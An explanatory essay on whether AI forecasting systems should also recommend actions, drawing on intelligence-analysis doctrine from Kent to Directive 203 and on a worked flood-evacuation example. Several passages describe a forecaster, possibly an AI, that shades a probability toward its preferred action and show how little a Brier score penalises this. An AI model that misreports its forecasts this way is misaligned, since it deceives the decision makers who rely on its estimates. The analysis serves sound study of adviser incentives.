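# Should AI systems that forecast risks also be allowed to recommend actions?

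## What a forecast is, what a recommendation is, and how an adviser can join them

People who have to act under risk usually rely on someone who knows the risk better than they do, as when a mayor asks a hydrologist about a river or a minister asks an intelligence analyst about a border. The adviser can estimate how probable the bad event is and can also recommend what to do about it. Increasingly, the adviser is an AI system, which can do both in one reply. This revives the old question of whether the same adviser should estimate a risk and recommend the response. The worry is that an adviser who favours a response will skew the estimate to support it.

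A *forecast* is a statement of how probable an event is, not of what anyone should do, such as "the valley has an 8% chance of flooding this week". A *recommendation* is a statement that the decision maker should take one action rather than another, such as "evacuate the valley". The decision maker is the person or body that receives the advice and chooses what to do.

The number in a forecast matters because nobody can check a vague phrase against events afterwards, and listeners can calculate very little from one. At a June 2026 panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that experts prefer phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

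### From a probability to an action

Suppose it costs 1 million to evacuate a valley below a swollen river. If the residents stay and the river floods, the loss is 10 million, all of which an evacuation would avert. With a flood probability of *p*, the expected loss from staying is *p* × 10 million, so evacuating has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds 10%. This threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting averts. A decision maker who evacuates above the threshold and stays below it is following a *decision rule*, a fixed way of turning forecasts into a choice of action.

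Those two figures reflect value judgments about what counts as a cost and how heavily, not facts about the river. Two hydrologists can agree that the flood has an 8% chance and still recommend different actions. One adds the residents' danger to the property damage and puts the loss at 15 million, which lowers the threshold to about 6.7%, so she recommends evacuation. The other thinks that people who flee a flood that never comes will stay at home next time, so he adds half a million to the cost of evacuating, gets a threshold of 15%, and recommends staying. More data about the river would lead them to the same recommendation only if it pushed the probability below 6.7% or above 15%.

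A recommendation combines a probability with a set of values. A decision maker who hears only "evacuate" learns that the adviser's probability is above the adviser's threshold for evacuating, but not what either number is.

Suppose the decision maker keeps to the 10% rule and the adviser knows it. The adviser believes the probability is 8% but reports 12% because they favour evacuation anyway, perhaps out of fear for the residents or because they own a share in the bus company. The town then evacuates, spending 1 million to avoid an expected loss of 0.8 million. By the adviser's own estimate, this leaves the town 200,000 worse off on average.

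That 12% is a *motivated forecast*, a reported probability that has moved toward what would support the adviser's favoured action, whether or not the adviser is aware of it. The definition covers both an adviser who lies and the hydrologist who has sincerely drifted from 8% to 12% after weeks of wanting the valley evacuated. Such forecasts are not unusual. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

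Many bad forecasts are not motivated by a preference for some action, and their errors are easier to correct. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater and reports that language models push their probabilities toward 50%. An event that deserves 85% may get 60%. The same tendency could raise the forecast for an 8% flood above the 10% threshold even if the adviser favoured no action. Because the direction of this error is known, a statistical correction that lowers low probabilities and raises high ones removes much of it. The direction of a motivated error depends on which action the adviser prefers. The same adviser, if opposed to evacuation, would report 8% while believing 12%, and no fixed correction can handle errors in both directions.

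### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If floods follow 8 of every 100 forecasts of 8%, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Calibration is necessary, but a forecaster can easily achieve it without being useful, by giving the valley's long-run flood rate every week whatever the weather. Tetlock therefore pairs calibration with resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't.

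The usual measure that combines both is the Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

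The squaring does real work. If the penalty were the plain gap, an adviser who believed 8% would get the best expected score by reporting 0%. With the squared gap, the best report is the true belief. That makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*: a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true probability, provided the report does not affect the outcome. (Where the forecast decides the action and the action changes the event, the guarantee lapses.) In the valley the condition holds, since buses do not move the river. The adviser who believes 8% faces these scores:

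| Report | Score if it floods | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8464 | 0.0064 | 0.0736 |
| 12% | 0.7744 | 0.0144 | 0.0752 |

The lie costs 0.0016. If the flood comes, the liar actually scores better than the honest adviser would have. For a belief *p* and a report *r*, the general formula is

$$\text{expected score} = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The adviser cannot change the first term, which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and because it is a square, small lies carry very little penalty. Our adviser misreported by more than it needed to, since a report of 10.1% would have flipped the decision with a penalty of about 0.0004.

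If the adviser's contract deducts 100,000 for each full point of Brier score, reporting 12% costs the adviser 160 in expectation, while the town loses 200,000. An adviser who stands to gain more than 160 from an evacuation therefore has a reason to lie. To outweigh a private gain of 10,000, the deduction would have to exceed 6.25 million per point, several times the cost of the evacuation.

Reputation is a weak substitute, because the lie barely changes a track record. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races, where lower is better. Superforecasters, the exceptionally accurate forecasters whom Tetlock identified through tournaments, averaged 0.086, and prices on the betting market Polymarket averaged 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which is still undecided. One four-point lie among 16 forecasts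 would add 0.0001 to the expected average, compared with the gap of 0.015 between the two averages.

Checking calibration would eventually expose an adviser who habitually lies, but for floods it would take a long time. If the adviser says 12% for 100 events that really have an 8% chance, about eight will happen instead of twelve, and luck alone moves that count by about three. The shortfall reaches two standard deviations only after about 260 forecasts.

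A second opinion may not help either, because honest forecasters can differ by as much as the lie changed the forecast. A week before the Senate election, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the Democrat in Kansas a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave 38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a case with closer agreement, on whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Two AI forecasters answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Even that range is five points wide, which is most of the gap between 8% and the town's threshold.

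### Four designs for an adviser

The simplest design is *forecast only*. The adviser reports 8% and stops, and the decision maker supplies the options and the values. The familiar model is intelligence work, where agencies have long told analysts to leave the choice of policy to others. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) lists the analyst's functions as forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights. At the Harvard panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, asked for something similar from AI. She wanted it to predict up to the point of decision and then leave the judgment and responsibility to humans.

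A probability alone can be hard to use, though. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, makes this complaint in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. People making a decision need to compare alternatives and know what would make the event more or less likely.

*Conditional forecasts for each option* partly address that complaint. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if the decision maker takes a stated action. Suppose the town could also lay sandbags for 0.3 million. The adviser reports that the chance of the 10 million loss is 8% if nobody acts, 3% with sandbags and close to zero with an evacuation. Adding the cost of each action to its expected loss gives 0.8 million, 0.6 million and 1 million, so sandbags have the lowest expected total cost. The town could not have learned this from the 8% figure alone. The adviser still has not said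 what to do, although somebody chose which options to include. Astral Codex Ten would have AI systems answer questions about whom to vote for in this way, by describing the likely world under each candidate and leaving the choice to the user.

Conditional forecasts can mislead decision makers, who usually want to know what an action would cause. Alexander (2026) draws this distinction in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. For example, officials tend to order evacuations when the river is already high, so floods are more common in weeks with an evacuation than in weeks without one. A forecaster who answers the literal question "How probable is a flood if the town evacuates?" will therefore give a higher probability than for a week without an evacuation, and a careless reader might conclude that evacuating causes floods. To avoid this, the forecaster can hold other circumstances fixed, such as the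 height of the river, and vary only the action. This multiplies the number of cases to forecast, which is impractical for people but only adds expense for an AI system.

It is less clear whether AI systems do this well. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models still did worse than the top superforecasters on such questions. To measure causal forecasts at all, the institute is turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

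Under *forecast plus recommendation*, the decision maker gets both statements and can check whether they are consistent. An adviser who says "8%, and evacuate" to a town whose threshold for evacuating is 10% has revealed a difference in values, which the two sides can argue about openly. But the same check gives the adviser a motive to distort the forecast to fit the recommendation, because saying "12%, and evacuate" would avoid the argument.

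With *recommendation only*, the adviser says "evacuate" and keeps the probability private, so there is no public forecast to distort or score. The adviser's values replace the decision maker's, and the town may not notice.

### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, at least on ordinary questions. The main measure is ForecastBench, a running test from the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI explains that it asks for probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows and scores them from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. Harford reports autumn scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. (The scale is a rescaled Brier score, and a forecaster at 68.9 who shaded every forecast by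 four points would slip only to about 68.6.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, and the institute concedes that its adjustment for this grows less reliable with time. But a comparison on shared questions also found little difference. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points a question, well within chance, whereas Metaculus had measured a gap of about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The users of AI forecasts include traders, one of whom, a startup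 founder, told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Bridgewater built its own system, and the company FutureSearch sells forecasts to the public. Its forecast about colds cost $8 and took five minutes.

People will also ask forecasters this good and this cheap for advice, and there are three positions on how they should respond. The first is that an adviser should only forecast, including conditional forecasts, and leave every choice of action to the decision maker. The second is that an adviser should do both, because whoever understands a risk best is often well placed to say what to do about it. The third is that an adviser may do both, but in separate steps, with the forecast fixed and recorded before anyone asks for a recommendation.

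## The case for forecasters who do not recommend

US intelligence has defended the forecast-only position for longer than any other institution. Most of the argument goes back to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined the government's wartime research staff in 1941. He later wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, thinks probably no book on US intelligence analysis has had more influence. From 1952 to 1967 Kent ran the office that wrote national estimates, the most formal forecasts US intelligence produces.

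When the war ended, the State Department took over the research staff and then split it among the bureaus that made policy for each region, where the researchers answered to the officials in charge. Kent resigned over this in 1946, and his book is partly an argument against it.

### Kent's doctrine

Kent's analysts inform the people who act but do not set objectives, draft policy or run operations themselves. They point out awkward facts that an official may be overlooking and, if asked, "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice".

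That permission already covers conditional forecasts. A mayor could ask Kent's analyst how likely the flood loss is with no action, with sandbags and with an evacuation. The analyst could give all three probabilities without breaking any rule, but could not then recommend the sandbags. If the mayor names the options, the analyst cannot steer the choice by leaving one out.

Kent also wanted analysts to belong to a separate organisation from the officials who use their work, but to receive what he called guidance from those officials. This meant that officials would keep telling analysts what decisions they were trying to make. Without guidance, analysts answer questions that nobody is asking, and Kent conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. As a compromise, he proposed that analysts and officials learn each other's work but report to different bosses.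 An AI system that receives only the question "Will the river flood?" has no such guidance. Nobody has told it that the mayor has to book the buses by Thursday, or that only the east bank is in doubt.

### Kent's reasons, and how far they apply to AI

Kent wanted analysts kept separate from policy officials mainly because he thought closeness skewed the analysts' judgment. An analyst who works under a policy official picks up that office's "slant" or "line". Kent thought hard questions were difficult enough without worrying about what the boss hopes to read. Good management could fix some other drawbacks of the arrangement, such as bosses who waste analysts' time on trivia, but Kent saw separation as the only cure for analysis skewed toward a boss's wishes and fears.

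*Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) gives an extreme example of what can happen when forecasting and recommending are not kept separate. In 1979 Yuri Andropov was both head of the KGB and a member of the Politburo, and had a key role in Soviet policy on Afghanistan. The KGB's reports served his alarmist and interventionist leanings, and the Soviet army invaded.

Part of this mechanism depends on the forecaster having a human career. An AI model has no promotion to lose, and a fresh copy has not spent years working alongside the people who want the evacuation. But the boss's wishes can still influence a model in other ways. A ministry that runs its own flood forecaster writes the system's instructions and words each question. It may also rate the answers, and a developer who trains the model on those ratings will teach it to give the answers the ministry liked. So Kent's remedy still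 makes sense for AI, and the office that favours an action should not instruct, rate or retrain the forecaster.

Another reason is how officials respond to warnings. In *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis uses handwritten notes to reconstruct lectures that Kent gave after retiring. Kent treated a warning as incomplete until the official hears it, believes it and acts. This standard tempts analysts to claim more than the evidence supports, because a hint rarely moves a busy official. Kent said of doing so, "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." Officials know that analysts overwarn, and they discount the warnings they hear.

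Discounting an analyst's forecasts causes harm later, when the analyst is honest. Suppose a town learns that its hydrologist adds about four points to risk estimates. The next time the hydrologist correctly reports a 12% risk, the town assumes it is 8% and the residents stay. Staying has an expected cost of 1.2 million, while evacuating would cost 1 million. The same can happen with an AI adviser. The problem may be worse with AI, because a single model can advise a thousand towns, and all of them have reason to distrust it if it is caught shading its forecasts in one.

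Kent, though, blamed overwarning on the fear of missing something important, not on a preference for particular policies. A ban on recommendations would not remove this bias, because an adviser who never recommends anything can still have that fear. So can the company behind an AI forecaster, which may expect worse headlines from one missed flood than from several false alarms.

In *Estimates and Influence*, an essay he prepared for a 1965 intelligence conference in London, Kent supposed that analysts with three wishes would ask to know everything, to be believed and to have a good influence on policy. He argued that analysts who put influence first risk becoming "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that". If they work instead on knowing more and being believed, they may gain influence as a result.

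Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis, argued in The American Interest in 2013 that officials already get more recommendations than they can use from lobbyists, think tanks, partisans and their own bureaucracies. These sources all have agendas, or officials assume they do, and they all shape their facts to fit. Officials lack an account from someone who isn't trying to get them to do anything. An analyst who starts making recommendations can no longer provide that account, and only adds to the advice officials already have. AI strengthens the argument, since any lobby can now produce a well-argued recommendation in minutes.

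Kent expected analysts who pushed policies to lose their audience, but that penalty may not apply to AI advisers. A company that sells one may find that customers like being told what to do and keep using it. The market would then not punish advocacy, and someone outside it would have to impose the rule against it.

A forecast-only adviser also leaves the decision to someone who answers for it. Kent divided the work by expertise, because analysts knew foreign countries and policymakers knew American politics. That division means little for a language model, which has read about both. President Nixon had a simpler reason. Warner recounts that in June 1969 he told intelligence officers to separate facts from opinions because he was the one who had to form the opinion, and "the only one who has to run". Voters can likewise remove a mayor who evacuates a valley for nothing, but not the hydrologist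 or the model. Nixon also suspected the CIA's analysts of being liberals who pushed their own policies, but of all the arguments for a forecast-only adviser, accountability depends least on whether the adviser is biased.

None of this guarantees accurate forecasts. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of Kent's office, concludes that its estimates were often wrong. In September 1962 the office judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive weapons in Cuba, but the missiles were there within weeks. Kent believed that analysts and officials had thought too much alike about Soviet intentions, so neither group properly weighed new information. The doctrine is meant only to keep an analyst's errors from matching what somebody wanted. This matters because, as the valley example showed, no fixed correction can remove errors that do.

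### The rule today

Congress has required intelligence to be "independent of political considerations" since 1992, according to Warner. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which made the new director of national intelligence responsible for ensuring that finished analysis meets this standard. The act also required that analysts have someone to whom they could bring complaints of bias.

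Intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the directive, analysts may not shape an assessment to advocate a policy, and their judgments must not be influenced by "the force of preference for a particular policy". This bans what this report calls motivated forecasts, but it doesn't ban recommendations. The agencies separately say in public that they make no policy recommendations. An analyst could keep that commitment and still break the directive by slanting an assessment toward a preferred policy.

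The directive also brings analysts closer to the decision, because their products should address "factors affecting opportunities for action". Willmoore Kendall, who reviewed Kent's book in 1949, and Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis in the 1980s, wanted analysts to go much further in this direction. For the valley, an analyst might write that most of the risk comes from water that an upstream dam will release on Tuesday. The town would then know what it could change, but the analyst would not have recommended changing it. But if the dam is the only opportunity the analyst mentions, most readers will take it as advice to call the dam's operator.

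Each agency checks its own products against the standards, and ODNI runs a wider review and reports the findings to Congress. Reviewers look for sources, plausible alternatives and an explanation of any change from earlier judgments. The explanation is probably the most useful safeguard against shading, because an analyst who moves from 8% to 12% has to give a reason that others can check. Analysts can also complain in confidence to an ombuds, who has no other job in ODNI and can advise, arbitrate and open an inquiry. Analysts from outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first.

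James Clapper, then the director, signed the current version of the directive on 2 January 2015, replacing one from June 2007. A later amendment put the ombuds in charge of a network of ombuds across the agencies. It is dated 21 January 2022, which cannot be right, because it cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, and the most recent amendment requires annual training in them. Neither amendment concerns the ban on policy preference.

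### Two failures called politicization

People use "politicization" for two different ways of breaking the rule. Analysts may bend a judgment toward a policy they prefer, or officials may press them to bend it toward the officials' policy. Warner calls the first bottom-up politicization and the second top-down.

Warner's best example of analysts bending their own judgment comes from the Vietnam War. From 1965 to 1970, the CIA's economic analysts argued that North Vietnam was not running arms through Sihanoukville, a port in officially neutral Cambodia. They kept this view as contrary signs accumulated, and changed it only in mid-1970, when Cambodia's new rulers handed over proof. Later interviews for a CIA history revealed that some participants had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse. The history attributes the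 error to intellectual bias reinforced by policy preferences.

Pressure from officials can be much cruder. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes working as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising and asked for a printout to use in a call with the president, which Curlee provided. Curlee writes that officials more often apply pressure without giving an order, by repeating a question until they like the answer or by no longer inviting people who give answers they dislike.

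Nobody knows how common either failure is. When Fingar oversaw analysis, ODNI anonymously surveyed about 20,000 analysts each year, asking whether they had experienced or knew of political pressure to change a judgment. The surveys typically produced fewer than a dozen reports, or a handful at most after duplicates were removed, and none described an attempt that had worked. That is reassuring about pressure, at least the kind that analysts notice and are willing to report. But the surveys could not detect people like the Sihanoukville analysts, who were under no pressure and may have thought they were right.

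The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. Closer review of drafts by leaders can help stop analysts from slipping their own politics into estimates, but it also gives leaders who want to interfere more chances to do so.

Analysts can hold back findings and officials can alter them in the same dispute. An ombuds who examined analysis of foreign threats to the 2020 US election found that some China analysts were reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the policies it might support, and that senior officials had delayed and rewritten findings about Russia. A standard review of the finished products had found no loss of objectivity. The ombuds found the evidence in emails and interviews about how the drafts had changed.

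### The Venezuela assessment

In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of US intelligence agencies into joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government was directing a gang called Tren de Aragua. Curlee, by then a White House official, relayed the request. He writes that its wording nearly matched the legal test in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows a president to remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it.

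The National Intelligence Council concluded in late February 2025 that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. On 15 March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act anyway, claiming that it was. Five days later *The New York Times* reported the council's finding. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, then asked Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, to "rethink" the assessment. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* quotes a 3 April email in which Kent asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

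The National Intelligence Council reviewed the evidence again and reached the same conclusion on 7 April. In its declassified memo, *Venezuela* (2025), analysts describe small, loosely organised cells and think it highly unlikely that the gang coordinates migrant smuggling on a large scale. The FBI dissented in part because its analysts believed, based on interviews with detained migrants, that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members reach the United States. Most other agencies did not find those interviews credible, since detainees had a reason to offer information that seemed valuable. The council published the disagreement and the reasons for it.

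The council's judgments were about a gang and a government, and it took no position on whom to deport. But the act appears to require a link to a foreign state, so everyone could see what each answer would mean for the policy. That requirement had the same effect as the town's 10% threshold. Once a decision maker's rule is public, an adviser can influence the decision as much by moving the estimate across the threshold as by making a recommendation.

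On 13 May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said the two had opposed Trump and that she was ending "the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community", but it gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda. The government was accusing the analysts of advancing their own preferences.

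Critics said that officials had pressed the analysts and then punished them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that without evidence to justify the dismissals, the workforce could only conclude that jobs depended on pleasing the president. According to Curlee, Collins held firm and Gabbard had him walked out of the building.

Some evidence supports the officials. CSIS points out that policymakers often ask for a second look, and that new interviews with migrants might have justified one. Barnes, Haberman and Savage report in *Trump appointee pressed analyst to redo intelligence on Venezuelan gang* that Joe Kent was pleased with the final memo and pushed to declassify it, which would be odd if he had demanded the opposite conclusion. One official denied that the removals had anything to do with the assessment. But little new information had come in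 since February, and the email of 3 April gives a political reason for the rewriting, not an analytic one. The evidence for pressure is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that Collins shaded the assessment consists of complaints that the government has described but not substantiated. It is harder to establish why Gabbard removed him, because the timing is suggestive but little else is public.

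The review that followed shows how a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Axios' *Scoop* reports a new requirement that Gabbard or her deputy for mission integration, William Ruger, approve council products. ODNI defended the extra review as a way to keep the products apolitical, while officials said it had drastically reduced the number of reports. Under Directive 203, the ombuds reports to the deputy for mission integration, so an analyst who complained to the ombuds that Ruger's office was distorting a report would be complaining to Ruger's subordinate.

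The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments that year. Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, citing her husband's cancer (Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence*, 2026). The CIA has since resumed some of the joint work (Banco and Landay, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, 2026). *Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, July 2026) quotes an account in *The Atlantic* of the CIA ombuds's annual survey, in which significantly more employees worried about political influence on analysis than before Trump's return. The results are not public, and nobody has said how many people responded. The survey can't be compared directly with Fingar's handful of cases because it asked about concern, not about attempts people had witnessed.

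### What a no-recommendation rule can do

The rule helps a little against analysts' own preferences. An adviser who gave the town only an estimate on Monday has no evacuation advice to defend when the river drops on Tuesday. But the adviser may still prefer one outcome. The Sihanoukville analysts did not need to recommend anything, because they knew what the Pentagon would do with a different answer. A ban on recommendations may even increase the temptation to skew the estimate, since it leaves the adviser no other way to affect the outcome.

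That is why Directive 203 covers preferences as well as recommendations. In an AI model, a preference's influence is much harder to detect than a recommendation. Anyone can check whether a model has recommended something by reading its answer, but finding out whether a preference moved its probability from 8% to 12% requires knowing what the model would have said without the preference. This difficulty is why AI systems built only to predict are appealing.

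The rule is poorly suited to preventing pressure from officials because it binds the wrong people. Curlee makes this complaint about Directive 203, which constrains the analyst who writes a report but not the leader who suppresses it. Curlee wants Congress to put the directive's standards into law, give the ombuds an inspector general's protections, and require leaders who substantively revise a report to explain why in writing and preserve the dissents.

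The rule gave the council some protection in 2025. The council had kept to the facts about the gang, so nobody could point to a policy argument in its work, and the accusation of bias had to rest on unnamed complaints. The estimate stood, and the analysts kept their reputation among many of their peers, but Collins and Langan-Riekhof still lost their posts.

An AI forecaster would have even less protection, because it is so easy to press. An official who dislikes the 8% doesn't have to fire anyone and can just ask again. If a model's answers scatter around 8% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of ten will be about 10.3% on average, enough to cross the town's threshold. The official can then show the mayor a real forecast from a model that isn't biased towards any action and has recommended nothing. A human analyst asked to "rethink" can refuse, go to the ombuds or talk to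 a reporter. With the model, there will be no record of the other nine forecasts unless someone other than the official keeps the log.

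## The case for advisers who do both

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had run Latin American research at the CIA's forerunner, reviewed Kent's book in 1949 and thought Kent had misunderstood what leaders need. Davis quotes Kendall's charge that American intelligence had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". In Kendall's view, analysts treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and thought their job was to read it to planners. He argued that leaders are trying to change events, so they need to know which parts of a situation they can influence.

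### Kendall's two kinds of prediction

Kendall's example was Charles de Gaulle, then out of office in France. An *absolute prediction* would be that de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. A *contingent prediction* would list the factors that will decide whether and when he comes to power, and how outsiders could influence them. An American official can only prepare for the first, but can use the second to decide where to apply pressure.

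Absolute predictions have a further problem when the reader can influence the event, because the forecaster has to guess what the reader will do. In the valley, the chance of the 10 million loss is 8% if nobody acts and 3% with sandbags. An adviser who thinks the town is 60% likely to lay sandbags should put the overall chance at 5%. That is the right number for an insurance company, but the same honest forecast can mislead the mayor, who can act on it. A mayor who takes 5% as the risk of doing nothing will expect to lose 0.5 million that way, less than the 0.6 million total for sandbags, and will leave the sandbags in the depot. The risk is then 8% and the expected loss is 0.8 million.

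Kendall also complained that intelligence reports considered only the American policy already in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic matters. He wanted analysts to write for elected leaders rather than the planners below them, because the leaders' picture of the world shapes the big decisions.

Kendall didn't quite call for recommendations. An analyst who makes the contingent prediction about de Gaulle tells officials what they could influence without telling them to do it, and Kent already let analysts compare courses of action if an official asked. Kent and Kendall differed more over who should raise the subject. Kendall doubted that officials would give analysts any guidance until analysts offered them more, so he wanted analysts to point out opportunities without being asked. Davis thinks the job Kendall had in mind most resembles that of a director on the National Security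 Council staff, and those directors do recommend policy.

### Gates and opportunity analysis

The review had little effect at the time, but Robert Gates brought similar ideas to the CIA's analysts when he took charge of them in 1982. Gates had worked on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s, and he complained that the analysts understood how every government worked except their own. He wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers". He also wanted every assessment to explain what its judgments meant for US policy, and preferably to point out an opportunity or threat facing the officials who would read it.

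Many analysts resisted. Davis was teaching a course for experienced CIA analysts at the time, and his students regularly cited Kent to argue against Gates. But by the early 1990s analysts were writing many more memos at officials' request, and new centres for counterterrorism and counternarcotics put analysts alongside the officers who ran operations. Few analysts, though, had taken up Kendall's idea of pointing out what the United States could influence. The reforms also left Gates open to the charge, which Kent would have predicted, that he had slanted reports on the Soviet Union. Former analysts testified to this in 1991, when the Senate was considering him for director of the CIA. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

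Supporters of this approach called it "opportunities-oriented analysis". Davis, in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002), quotes a list of the four things it should help officials identify:

- opportunities to advance US interests
- the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements
- factors that the United States can influence
- the likely results of given US actions

The third item is Kendall's contingent prediction and the fourth is a conditional forecast. Only the first comes close to a recommendation. Doug MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis in the 1990s, compared the analyst to a football scout. The scout studies the opponent's weaknesses rather than trying to predict the score, and the coach uses that work to plan the game and choose the plays.

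Davis concluded that Kent's and Kendall's doctrines are compatible, and that analysts can keep their independence and still help make policy for limited periods. The CIA already lent analysts to policy offices for a year or two, and Davis asked why it could not lend them for a week or a day. His condition was that nobody present their work there as an intelligence assessment.

In his 2002 paper, Davis also advises analysts to make sure officials have heard the bad news, and then to set out what the United States could do about it, with costs and benefits. He thought officials would take warnings about what they can't do more seriously from someone who also told them what they could. If so, officials will pay less attention to forecasts from an adviser who only forecasts. Davis bases this on long experience, not measurements. A commission chartered by Congress shared his priorities in 1996,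 when it judged that analysts were in greater danger of becoming irrelevant than of becoming politicized.

### Moving analysts into policy offices

Some recent critics of Kent think distance from policy also makes forecasts less accurate. *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) re-examines the failed 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev was responding partly to American missiles in Turkey, and Brown, a former intelligence officer, argues that the analysts missed this provocation because they were so detached from policymaking. Kent drew almost the opposite lesson, that analysts and officials had thought too much alike. Brown is surely right that forecasters need to know what an opponent is responding to in order to predict the response. But a briefing on the missiles in Turkey would have met that need without the analysts advising on whether to put them there.

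In *Intelligence and Policymaking*, Gomez (2023) proposes placing analysts permanently in policy offices at every level, while colleagues at their home agencies supply them with conventional analysis. He argues that the fear of politicization is exaggerated because officials rarely try to distort analysis. Thomas Fingar's surveys agree, but neither they nor Gomez's argument accounts for analysts who slant their work without being asked. Gomez accepts that people tend to tell officials what they think officials want to hear, but he trusts the ethic of objectivity that analysts have developed over 75 years to limit this. An AI system in a ministry has that ethic only to the extent that its developer succeeded in training it to.

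### Forecasts that nobody turns into options

Forecasters outside government now make a complaint much like Gates's. In 2025, a month after the release of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* that such work impresses onlookers but hardly affects the plans of AI policy organisations, even those closest to the forecasters. In his view, many people predict AI progress or lobby about it, but almost nobody works out what the predictions imply for the lobbying. One of his examples is legislation that applied to AI models above a certain amount of computing power. Its supporters failed to allow for how imprecise that threshold would become as the technology advanced.

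Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. For example, an organisation that expects job losses to be AI's first big effect would ally with unions and build its hiring and proposals around that expectation. This may be a good strategy for a lobby, but it would make the organisation a bad place for a forecaster. Leicht accepts that a wrong bet could make the organisation nearly obsolete, so its staff would have a strong reason to keep reporting that job losses are likely.

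*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, warns against betting heavily on one outcome. It offers twenty policy options that draw on five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement.

Options that work under many scenarios also make it harder to sway a decision with a distorted forecast. Suppose sandbags in the valley would cut any flood risk by the same proportion. They are then the cheapest choice for any risk between about 5% and 19%. An adviser who reports an 8% risk as 12% will change the decision of a town that knows only about staying and evacuating, but a town that also knows about sandbags will lay them either way. To get an evacuation, the adviser would have to report nearly 19%, at about 28 times the Brier score penalty of the smallest lie that would work if the town didn't know about sandbags. So an adviser who thinks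 of a good option can protect the town from distorted forecasts, including the adviser's own.

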